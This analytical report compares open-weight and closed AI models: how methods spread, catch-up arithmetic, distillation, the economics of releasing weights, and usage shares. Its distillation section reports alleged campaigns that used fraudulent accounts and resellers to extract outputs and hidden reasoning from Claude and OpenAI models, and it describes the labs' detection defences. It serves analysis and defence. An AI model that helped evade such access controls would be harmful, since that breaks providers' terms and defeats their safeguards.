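Developers sometimes publish similar techniques too close together for copying to be plausible. In February 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot published attention designs within two days of each other that both select relevant blocks of text. According to Fu and colleagues, DeepSeek's version selects blocks with compressed attention scores, while Moonshot's compares each query with the averaged keys of a block. Both companies had the same problem and had read the same earlier papers, so they arrived at similar solutions using different methods.

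The spread of looped models is harder to trace. These models run some layers more than once, which adds computation but no weights. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, for example, runs 28 of its 78 layers twice, so each token goes through 106 layers. Between July and November 2026, the Chinese developer Nanbeige, NVIDIA, Thinking Machines Lab and Z.ai all released looped models. They may have copied one another or all gone back to an idea that Google researchers published in 2018.

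The biggest gap in the evidence is what closed laboratories take from open ones. They can read every DeepSeek paper on the day it appears and test the methods on far larger clusters, so they have probably used some of them. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't disclosed enough about their current models for outsiders to know which methods they took or how much those methods saved.

### Efficiency also helps the leader

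*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of better chips and methods, which reduce the cost of a given capability. More developers can afford that capability (the access effect), and each developer gets a better model for the same money (the performance effect). The developers with the most compute therefore still tend to reach new capabilities first, while old ones become widely available.

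Suppose a leader and a follower both adopt a method that triples efficiency. A follower with 10²⁵ FLOP can now do what used to take 3 × 10²⁵, and a leader with 5 × 10²⁶ can do what used to take 1.5 × 10²⁷. The leader still has fifty times as much effective compute. If scores rise by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in compute, the gap in points also stays the same. The nearly constant gap on Epoch AI's index is consistent with this.

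The argument also gives a way to estimate how long a follower needs to match what the leader can do today. If the follower has 1/k of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years the follower catches up with today's leader when gᵗ = k:

t = ln k / ln g

Estimates of g vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. The study measured performance by how well models predict text, which leaves out most gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

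In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how quickly the compute needed to train a model to a given score on the Artificial Analysis index fell between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores, he tracked the smallest training run that had reached it. The median decrease was about 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement gave 60-fold. He called it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

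The table uses k = 50, roughly the ratio of Grok 4's compute to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. The last column is for a follower that also increases its own compute 2.2-fold a year, about as fast as DeepSeek's pre-training compute grew between V3 and V4-Pro.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Time needed from efficiency alone | Time needed if compute also grows 2.2-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 3.6 years | 2.1 years |
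| 6-fold | 2.2 years | 18 months |
| 16-fold (Scher, median) | 17 months | 13 months |
| 60-fold (Scher, weighted average) | 11 months | 10 months |

The observed lag is much shorter, roughly two to six months for most of the releases Raschka measured. Efficiency alone would produce a four-month lag only if g were 50³, or 125,000 a year, which is implausible.

The factor of 50 is probably too large, since it compares V4-Pro with the largest known training run. Epoch AI's estimates imply a ratio between 1 and 10 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With k = 5 and a 16-fold yearly gain, the follower needs seven months. The ratio for the closed flagship models of 2026 is unknown.

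Some of the difference also comes from how testers measure the lag. The lag is longer on private tests, and testers count it from the day a closed model goes on sale, while the calculation starts when the leader has the capability. Correcting for both might bring the lag close to a year, which is within the table's range at the fastest rates of progress.

Followers may also save compute by knowing what the leader has already shown to work, as with o1. Denain and Wu's comparison of research budgets gave mixed evidence on this. Finally, followers can train on the leader's outputs, which contain some of what the leader used its compute to learn. Scher's rates can't show how much these advantages contribute, because he measured them on models that had caught up by any means. If those models learned from closed ones, the 16-fold and 60-fold figures already include the benefit. Only Ho and colleagues'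 slower rate comes mostly from a period before such copying was common. At that rate alone, a developer with a fiftieth of the compute would be years behind.

So far, developers who publish their methods have gained most from one another. Z.ai, Moonshot and Mistral have all used DeepSeek's attention mechanism in their best models without paying for it. University groups can also start with a design that a company has already tested on thousands of chips. The leading developers can use the same papers, and they have more compute for applying them.

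## How much do developers gain by training on a closed model's outputs?

Distillation, or training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, may help explain why open-weight developers are months rather than years behind closed ones. In experiments with small models, distillation improved reasoning more than reinforcement learning alone, sometimes for a few dollars. Nobody has published a test of how much it helped DeepSeek, Moonshot or the other developers of large open-weight models.

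### What a paying customer can copy

The most informative kind of distillation uses the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, as DeepSeek does when it merges its own specialist models. If the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the student learns all three numbers from a single example. This method requires the teacher's weights or its raw output for every token, and normally both models must split text into the same tokens. Outsiders can't use it on the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but anyone with enough hardware can use it on an open-weight model.

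A customer of a closed model normally sees only the text. In the example, each request shows the customer one of the three tokens, and after 100 requests their estimate of the 30% token's probability could still be off by about 9 percentage points. But the text is still useful for training. A developer can send questions, save the answers and fine-tune the student to predict them token by token, which takes only a paid account.

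Developers who train on a closed model's outputs often don't see the reasoning that current models write out before they answer. Anthropic and OpenAI withhold these transcripts, and The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic's view that they are the most valuable training data.

### What experiments have found

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested text distillation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. The models picked up ChatGPT's style, and human raters judged their outputs about as good as ChatGPT's. However, the models did not pick up its accuracy. On benchmarks, they closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the imitation data covered heavily.

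Researchers later got much better results by copying reasoning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model that showed its reasoning at the time. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, above the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview. Part of the gain came from making the model reason for longer during the test, and the whole gain amounts to nine more correct answers out of 30. On graduate-level science questions, the model's score rose from 49.0% to 59.6%, still below o1-preview's 73.3%.

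A thousand examples probably taught the model to reason at length with what it had learned in pre-training, since they were too few to teach it much mathematics. That would also explain why the 2023 student models, which had much weaker base models, gained so little.

DeepSeek tested what distillation adds more directly in its R1 paper. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone and fine-tuned another on about 800,000 examples made with R1.

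| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The comparison may overstate the benefit of distillation, because more reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap. DeepSeek also had access to R1's full reasoning, which customers of closed models don't get. It concluded that distillation is economical for small models, but that surpassing the teacher may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

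Developers can copy agent behaviour too. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 5,000 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts at repairing software. The resulting model solved 40.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which they reported as the best result for an open model at the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 58%.

The evidence from 2026 is weaker because it comes from a company with a stake in the answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company's own research found significant gains in coding, reasoning and agent work from fewer exchanges than its rivals had collected. The research also found gains in subjects that the copied text barely covered, the opposite of the 2023 result. The report gives no scores, so outsiders can't check either claim.

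### Does imitation break down on long tasks?

An agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job, and there is a standard argument that imitation fails over such distances. The student learns from situations that the teacher got into. Once it does something the teacher wouldn't have done, it may face a situation that its training data doesn't cover, and is then more likely to go wrong again. If the chance of departing from the teacher is 1% at each step, the chance of at least one departure in 100 steps is

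1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

For ten steps it is just under 10%. On average, a student that never recovers spends about 37 of the 100 steps off the teacher's path, while one that recovers immediately spends one.

The calculation assumes that the risk is the same at every step, whatever happened before. The conclusion that the student will fail also assumes that every departure does harm and that the student can't recover. Both of these further assumptions are doubtful in software work, where a bug usually has several possible fixes and an agent can run the tests and try again if they fail. If the student repaired nine out of ten departures, the chance of an unrepaired one in 100 steps would fall to about 9.5%.

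Reinforcement learning after imitation weakens the argument further. The model practises on its own attempts, so it meets the situations its mistakes lead to. Training rewards it for finishing the task by any method, so it can also overtake its teacher. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained the Go program AlphaGo to imitate human experts and then to improve by playing against itself. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the network trained only to imitate.

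A closed model can help at this stage too, by writing practice tasks or grading the student's attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria and used the grades as the reward. The student still has to generate the attempts itself, which takes chips.

### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had gone through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. In September, it accused seven companies. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to each. The September figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

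| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | not named | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| SenseTime | not named | no figure |

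Anthropic based the February attributions on network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught the MiniMax campaign in progress. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

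The number of exchanges is a poor measure of training data. A single agent task can take dozens of exchanges, and Anthropic alleges that some of the traffic was customer requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed to Claude, returning its answers as if Kimi or DeepSeek had written them. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days and saved at least some of the answers for training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February report are fewer than the 800,000 examples it used to distil R1 into smaller models, while July's 12.1 million are about 15 times that number of examples.

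OpenAI has made similar claims. In February it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, describes an attempt, begun in early July, to extract hidden reasoning. The campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July at 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*). OpenAI linked a core group to Moonshot but didn't say how many attempts succeeded or which models they targeted. Google has documented similar activity without naming anyone, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

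A newer allegation concerns Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model with the shortest lag. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that Moonshot relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs to train it, and that DeepSeek did the same for an update of V4.1-Flash. None of the three companies had confirmed this, and nobody has published logs or training data to support it.

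The accused companies have said little. None of the three companies named in February had replied when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). In July, Moonshot denied that Kimi K3 came from distillation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and said distillation was widely used. Anthropic accused SenseTime three months later.

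According to The Stack, eight researchers from seven institutions found signs that Moonshot may have obtained hidden reasoning from American models, and also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Their evidence is more independent than a competitor's claim, but similar outputs alone can't prove what a company trained on.

No court has tested any of these accusations. Distillation itself is legal, and many laboratories use it on their own models. The dispute is mainly about contracts, because OpenAI's terms generally forbid customers to build competing models with its outputs. Anthropic also alleges the use of stolen credit cards or access keys, which would be a criminal matter. US agencies accused six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train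 home-grown rivals* reports that American officials had raised the matter in Chengdu in July. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific.

Much distillation in China is done openly. The same article describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT* reports that in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model.

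### Defences and their cost to honest users

Closed labs defend against distillation mainly by hiding their models' reasoning and finding the accounts that distillers use. Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt the full reasoning that their services return to developers. Anthropic also looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, blocks requests that appear designed to extract reasoning, and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggests that these measures cut the data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

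Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction may be smaller. Some distillers may also have switched to other companies' models. Sources quoted by IBTimes UK said that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser.

Safeguards against distillation also affect honest customers. They can't read a model's full reasoning, which makes it harder to check how the model reached its answer. Anthropic claims that its filter wrongly flags less than 0.1% of cases, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If that rate applies to individual requests, a company that sends a million legitimate requests a day could have up to 1,000 blocked.

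Developers of agents face more work. Programs that run long tasks often shorten or rewrite the earlier conversation to save tokens. Anthropic's newest models now return an error if a developer has changed the text before a piece of hidden reasoning, according to the company's *Preserved thinking*. The developer can drop that reasoning instead, but then the model may write many more tokens, which the customer pays for. Developers can avoid the problem by reworking their programs to use Anthropic's own tools for shortening conversations. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 but only accounts opened since 31 August on several other models.

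### How much of the lag could distillation explain?

Distillation can't replace pre-training. If we assume 2,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Copied outputs are useful mostly after pre-training, in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Some of the progress also came without obvious copying. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and V4-Flash's base model improved on V3.2's. Closed models may still have contributed indirectly. DeepSeek acknowledged in 2025 that the web pages it collected for V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it denied adding them on purpose.

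The earlier estimates set an upper limit on the gain from distillation. With efficiency improving threefold a year, a follower with a fifth of the leader's compute would need about 18 months to catch up, and one with a fiftieth would need 3.6 years. If the true lag is about a year, followers are catching up between half a year and two and a half years sooner than these estimates predict. Distillation can explain only part of that difference, because followers also benefit from other things, including faster progress in training methods and knowledge of what has already worked. Taboga calls the effectiveness and cost of distillation unresolved, and the public evidence supports that view. Distillation has probably shortened the lag, most of all in coding and reasoning, but nobody can yet say whether by weeks or by a year.

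The cleanest experiment would be to train two copies of a large base model with the same compute, one with closed-model outputs and one without, and compare them on private tests. The accused companies could do this but have little reason to publish the result. An auditor with access to a provider's account logs and a developer's training data could at least establish what the developer copied.

A developer that doesn't distill rival models would be a useful comparison. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred his researchers from doing so and accepted slower progress. ByteDance is not among the seven companies that Anthropic accused. But it has more money and computing power than most of them, so comparing it with DeepSeek or Moonshot wouldn't isolate the effect of distillation.

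The new defences may provide a rougher test of how much distillation matters. If they hold and distillation matters a great deal, open-weight models trained from late 2026 onwards should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days is weak evidence either way, because Moonshot released it only three weeks after Anthropic announced its results and may have used a different teacher. The US government also announced tighter limits on chip sales to China on 16 November, so either the defences or the chip limits could cause a longer lag in 2027.

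## Why do companies give weights away, and who uses them?

Training a large model costs millions of dollars, and publishing its weights gives competitors a free copy. Many companies that publish weights make money by selling something else customers need along with the model, such as chips or cloud computing. Companies without such a product have other reasons, including publicity and recruitment. Buyers still spend most of their money on closed models, although open-weight models usually cost much less per token.

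### Giving away one layer to sell another

Two products are complements if people use them together, like printers and ink. When printers get cheaper, people buy more ink, so an ink company may gain from giving printers away. A language model is a complement to the chips that run it and to the cloud service that houses the chips.

Suppose a company can either sell its model only through its own cloud or publish the weights. Let h be its profit on computing per million tokens and f the extra fee it can charge for the model. Customers buy a volume Q if the model is closed. If it is open, they run a volume Q′ in all, and a share s of that stays on the company's cloud. Then

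profit if closed = (h + f) × Q

profit if open = h × s × Q′

and publishing the weights pays if

s × Q′ / Q > 1 + f / h

The training cost doesn't affect the choice because it is the same either way. Suppose a company makes a profit of $0.50 per million tokens on computing. If it could charge $0.25 extra for the model, publishing the weights pays only if the volume on its own cloud rises by more than half. If rivals already give away equally good models, the extra charge is close to zero and any added volume is a gain. A company with the best model might charge $5 extra, so its volume would have to grow elevenfold for publishing to break even.

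By this reasoning, the leader should keep its best model closed, and companies somewhat behind should give theirs away if they have something else to sell. This broadly matches what companies do, since OpenAI and Anthropic lead and keep their flagship models closed.

Taboga expects open-weight models to redistribute the industry's profits among companies rather than eliminate them, much as free software did in the 1990s, when value shifted towards infrastructure, support and customer relationships. Companies that sell only the part that has become free can still lose heavily.

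### Amazon's case for Ergo

Amazon first tried to compete directly with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by selling its own closed models, called Nova, according to AI Central's *Amazon Endorses Open Weight*. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon's cloud division AWS, now says that Nova is no longer a frontier model, though it still has tens of thousands of users.

Amazon probably couldn't have charged much extra for Ergo either, because customers who want the best model can buy Claude, and those who want something cheaper can get Kimi's weights for free. Amazon reports that on AI SWE, a private test of software tasks from its own businesses, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 85.3%, Ergo 65.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 58.6%.

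Computing is the main complement to model weights. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, points out that Amazon can give a model away and still make money running it, which companies that only make models can't do. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for the model on Bedrock, its service for renting models.

But Amazon could earn money from hosting without training a model. Bedrock already offers more than 100 open-weight models from other companies, according to Gillin. Amazon executives give two reasons for building one anyway. The first is a lack of strong American open-weight models, which Ron Diamant, a vice president in the chip division, called "a miss in the market" in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). The second is that AWS customers worry about the security of foreign models and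 whether they will keep access to them, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026).

The other reason is that a fast model anyone can try is useful advertising for Amazon's chips. Wood says that developing the model and the chips together was the key to making Ergo cheap and fast. Ergo generates more than 400 tokens per second on Amazon's Trainium3 chip and up to 2,200 in Turbo mode, which adds a second chip that holds the model in fast on-chip memory. Amazon's in-house chips, including Trainium, passed an annual revenue rate of $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and the company plans to sell Trainium to outside customers from late 2027, according to International Business Times Australia.

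Amazon also increases the share of Ergo's use that stays on its own cloud (s in the formula). TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), reports that Amazon optimised Ergo for its own chips and that it is unclear how easily others will be able to run it at first. Large hosting companies must negotiate a separate licence deal. According to ABC Money, customers who rent Ergo on Bedrock also get legal protection if someone claims that its outputs infringe intellectual property.

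Amazon has reasons to limit the strategy. It also sells Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's models on Bedrock and has invested in both companies, so it would lose something if Ergo took much of their business. Diamant says Amazon's engineers still prefer Claude for some work and use Ergo where time and cost matter most. Ergo is too new to show whether it brings in enough computing revenue to pay for itself.

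### What licences reveal about Nvidia and Alibaba

Nvidia sells chips to nearly every company that trains or runs models, so it gains when people use more AI on its hardware, whoever made or hosts the model. Its permissive licence for open models therefore has no clause like Amazon's restricting rival hosts. Amazon has that clause because it earns from Ergo mainly when customers run it on AWS.

Nvidia's open models can also protect its chip business. If the most popular open-weight models ran best on Huawei's or Amazon's chips, some buyers would have a reason to leave Nvidia. A strong model that Nvidia has tuned for its own hardware encourages them to stay, although the model's licence doesn't require that hardware.

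Alibaba's position is closer to Amazon's because it runs a large cloud business in China. It gives away most Qwen models but has kept some of the largest for its own cloud. Taboga says Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi can earn money from models through their other businesses. Investors seem to agree. When Kimi K3 came out, those companies' shares moved little, while the shares of two Chinese companies that mainly sell models fell sharply. Taboga warns that other news affected prices at the same time, so the evidence is only suggestive.

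### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek and Moonshot do not fit the complement theory well. Neither sells chips or runs a large cloud business, and anyone may host DeepSeek-V4 without paying DeepSeek. Reputation is part of the reason they release weights. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company lost little by publishing, that engineers took satisfaction in seeing others follow their work, and that a closed model gave only a temporary lead. Publishing therefore helps to attract staff, whom DeepSeek needs more than most companies do because it has fewer chips than its American rivals.

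Releasing weights also lets Chinese companies reach foreign customers who would not send them data. According to Anews, Amazon Bedrock offers DeepSeek V3.2, Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Next and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An American bank can use DeepSeek V3.2 through Bedrock without sending prompts to China. DeepSeek gains users this way but earns no fee, so the benefit must come later or indirectly, for example when programmers build tools around its models.

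A company without enough chips to serve all its customers also loses little by releasing its weights and letting others serve the rest. Moonshot, for example, had to turn away new subscribers for a time after it released Kimi K3. The publicity from a release can also be worth money. Taboga notes reports that Moonshot was seeking to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion in the days after K3's release.

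Reputation might not be enough reason to keep publishing weights if either company took a clear lead. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about the software industry, observes that open-weight models have never had a decisive lead over closed ones, so nobody has yet had to choose between charging for a much better model and publishing it for goodwill.

### Meta's two reversals

Meta earns its money from advertising and didn't sell access to its models when it started releasing them. In February 2023 it offered the first Llama model only to researchers who applied, but the weights soon leaked. It released Llama 2 that July for commercial use, excluding companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Very few companies have that many users, and most of them are Meta's direct competitors.

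Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explained why Meta gave its models away in an open letter in July 2024. Meta's business was not selling access to models, so releasing them did not cost it the revenue that a closed lab would lose. He did not want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, and he expected competition to keep any single model from being a large advantage. In the formula, Meta's f was close to zero. Meta gained cheaper and better AI for its own products as outside developers improved the tools around Llama.

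The Llama 4 models of April 2025 disappointed many developers, and Meta never released the largest one it had announced. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, citing safety risks. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. By then it had spent heavily on a new research team, and publishing a model good enough to sell would have meant giving up more revenue. Safety concerns and the wish to recover that spending were both reasons to keep the model closed, so the decision doesn't show which mattered more.

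Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026 and called it the most capable open-weight model from the United States. The Indian Express interprets the release as an attempt to regain lost ground while Chinese companies dominate open weights. It adds that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at the command line. In Amazon's December tests, Muse Spark Open scored 56.6% on the DeepSWE software benchmark, compared with 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2% for Ergo. Few customers would have paid a premium for the model, so Meta gave up little by publishing its weights.

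### What companies hold back

Most companies that publish weights keep something that they can still sell.

| Company | Publishes | Keeps or restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Ergo | hosting by large rivals, and Turbo mode on its own chips |
| Alibaba | most Qwen models | some of the largest Qwen models |
| Mistral | Large 4 | hosting by anyone else; Medium 3 remained proprietary |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | two weeks of exclusive sales before the weights came out |
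| Meta | Muse Spark Open | Muse Spark, closed for six months before the open version |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | its flagship models |
| Google | Gemma | Gemini |
| xAI | Grok 2.5 | the weights, until a year after it first sold the model |

xAI's delay is the simplest case. A model loses value as better ones appear, so after a year xAI gave up few sales by publishing the weights. Moonshot waited only two weeks because open-weight rivals were releasing models nearly every month. Mistral's stricter licence for Large 4 fits its finances. Mistral earns money by serving its own models, so a large cloud company that offered the same model more cheaply would take customers from it.

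Large companies may therefore stop publishing weights when their models become valuable enough, or when the business that pays for them changes. Nobody can recall weights that are already published, so a start-up that has built its product around an open-weight model can keep that version for as long as it likes, but it may have to pay for the next one.

### Who uses open-weight models

The best public data on usage comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch easily among hundreds of models through one account. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 100 trillion tokens of its traffic, including both prompts and responses. Open-weight models had risen to about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Over the year to November they averaged about 27%, split almost equally between Chinese and other developers. Chinese open-weight models grew from as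 little as 1.2% of weekly tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks.

Customers spread their use across more open-weight models over time. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for more than half of open-weight tokens in late 2024. A year later, no single model had more than a quarter, and models from MiniMax and Moonshot had gained substantial traffic within months. Aubakirova and colleagues take this as a sign that users switch easily.

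The open-weight share kept growing in 2026. In a snapshot from about June, Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* put open-weight models at 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that he could classify as open or closed. The closed share fell from about two thirds to 30.9%, but customers may still have used closed models more than before. Taboga reports that closed-model use continued to grow after R1. If that also held on OpenRouter, the site's total traffic must have more than doubled between the two dates, with most of the growth going to open-weight models.

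These shares are a poor guide to the market as a whole. MIT's business school, MIT Sloan, estimates that OpenRouter handles about 1% of global spending on running AI models. Frank Nagle, an economist who has studied its data, says the site attracts people who are more willing to use open models, because its purpose is to let users switch between models. Large companies often buy directly from Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider, and chats in ChatGPT or Claude's own apps don't pass through OpenRouter. OpenRouter also doesn't count models that companies run on their own servers. That omission has the opposite effect, understating the share of open models, because closed models can run that way only under special deals.

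Tokens are also a poor measure of importance. An agent that sends its whole conversation to the model at each of 50 steps can use about three million tokens on one job, as many as 3,000 chats of 1,000 tokens each. A few heavy users of a cheap model can shift the shares by several percentage points. The authors also have a commercial interest. Most work at OpenRouter, and the others work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that has invested in it.

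Surveys of businesses have produced very different results. The venture firm Menlo Ventures asked companies in mid-2025 how they divided their AI work and found that open-weight models handled 13% of it, down from 19% six months earlier. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so it isn't neutral either, and its survey predates Kimi K3 and Ergo. Open-weight models may well have gained share among businesses since then, but the OpenRouter figures can't show by how much.

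Companies that do choose open weights often want control more than savings. Gupta (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, says that running Ergo on one's own machines costs more than renting it, and that businesses accept this to keep their data. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose each of the four GB300 chips that Ergo needs costs an invented $4 an hour. Four of them cost about $140,000 a year, even when idle. With nine input tokens for every output token, Bedrock charges

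0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $3 = $1.20 per million tokens

so the same money buys about 117 billion tokens a year, or 320 million a day. A company that uses less than that pays more per token on its own chips. A bank with strict rules on customer data may still prefer them, although Business Standard reports that Bedrock doesn't store Ergo's prompts or outputs either.

### How large is the price gap?

Nagle and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and found that closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. In the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, Nagle writes that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. MIT Sloan's account of the study, quoted by the newsletter writer Liao, gives prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones,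 a ratio of about eight.

Closed models had 96% of revenue and 80% of volume, and open models had 4% and 20%, so closed models earned about six times as much revenue per unit of volume (96/80 = 1.2, against 4/20 = 0.2). But the shares are rounded, and a ratio of eight would have given closed models 97% of revenue, barely different from 96%. The ratios of six and eight may also come from different ways of averaging. The public figures only support a range of six to eight times.

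Prices vary widely around this average. In July 2026, Tunguz compared prices for a mix of nine input tokens to every output token. The median open-weight frontier model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash was about 90% cheaper. GPT-5.2 was no longer OpenAI's newest model by then, so the gap to the current flagships was larger. On the same mix, Amazon's Ergo costs $1.20, about a twelfth of Claude Fable 5's July price of $14 and about a sixth of GPT-5.6 Sol's price. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* puts it at a tenth of the price of the closed models it trails, which falls between those two figures.

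### Why buyers still pay more

Nagle and Yue found that open models often reach 90% or more of the performance of closed ones, according to ITPro. MIT Sloan reports that buyers could cut their costs by about 70% by switching to open models. Buyers who stay with closed models are either overpaying or getting something that prices and benchmarks don't measure.

Failed attempts explain part of it. If a closed model solves 95% of a company's tasks and an open one reaches 90% of that score, the open model solves 85.5%. It then fails almost three times as often, and somebody has to notice and repair each failure. The tests in the comparison may also flatter open-weight models, which do worse on private tests than on public ones. If c is the price of an attempt, p the share that succeeds and F the staff time lost on each failure, then

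cost per solved task = (c + (1 − p) × F) / p

Ergo's attempts on AI SWE cost $1.41 on average, and 65.4% succeeded. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 85.3% of its attempts. This example uses invented figures of $6 per attempt for Claude Opus 5.5 and $20 of an engineer's time per failure.

| | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per solved task, ignoring staff time | $2.16 | $7.03 |
| Cost per solved task, with $20 per failure | $12.74 | $10.48 |

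Claude becomes the cheaper choice once a failure costs more than about $14. The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This assumption favours Ergo, because a task that a model fails once is usually hard. For work that software can check, F is close to zero and the model with the lower price costs less overall.

Switching models also costs money. A company that has built a product on Claude has written instructions for Claude, tested the results and taken its contract through legal and security reviews. It would have to repeat much of this to move to another model. A developer on OpenRouter may only have to change the model's name, which is another reason OpenRouter's users don't represent large companies well. Suppose switching costs $200,000 in staff time. Even if the new model were free, a company that spends $50,000 a year on tokens would need four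 years to recover that, while one that spends $5 million a year would need about two weeks.

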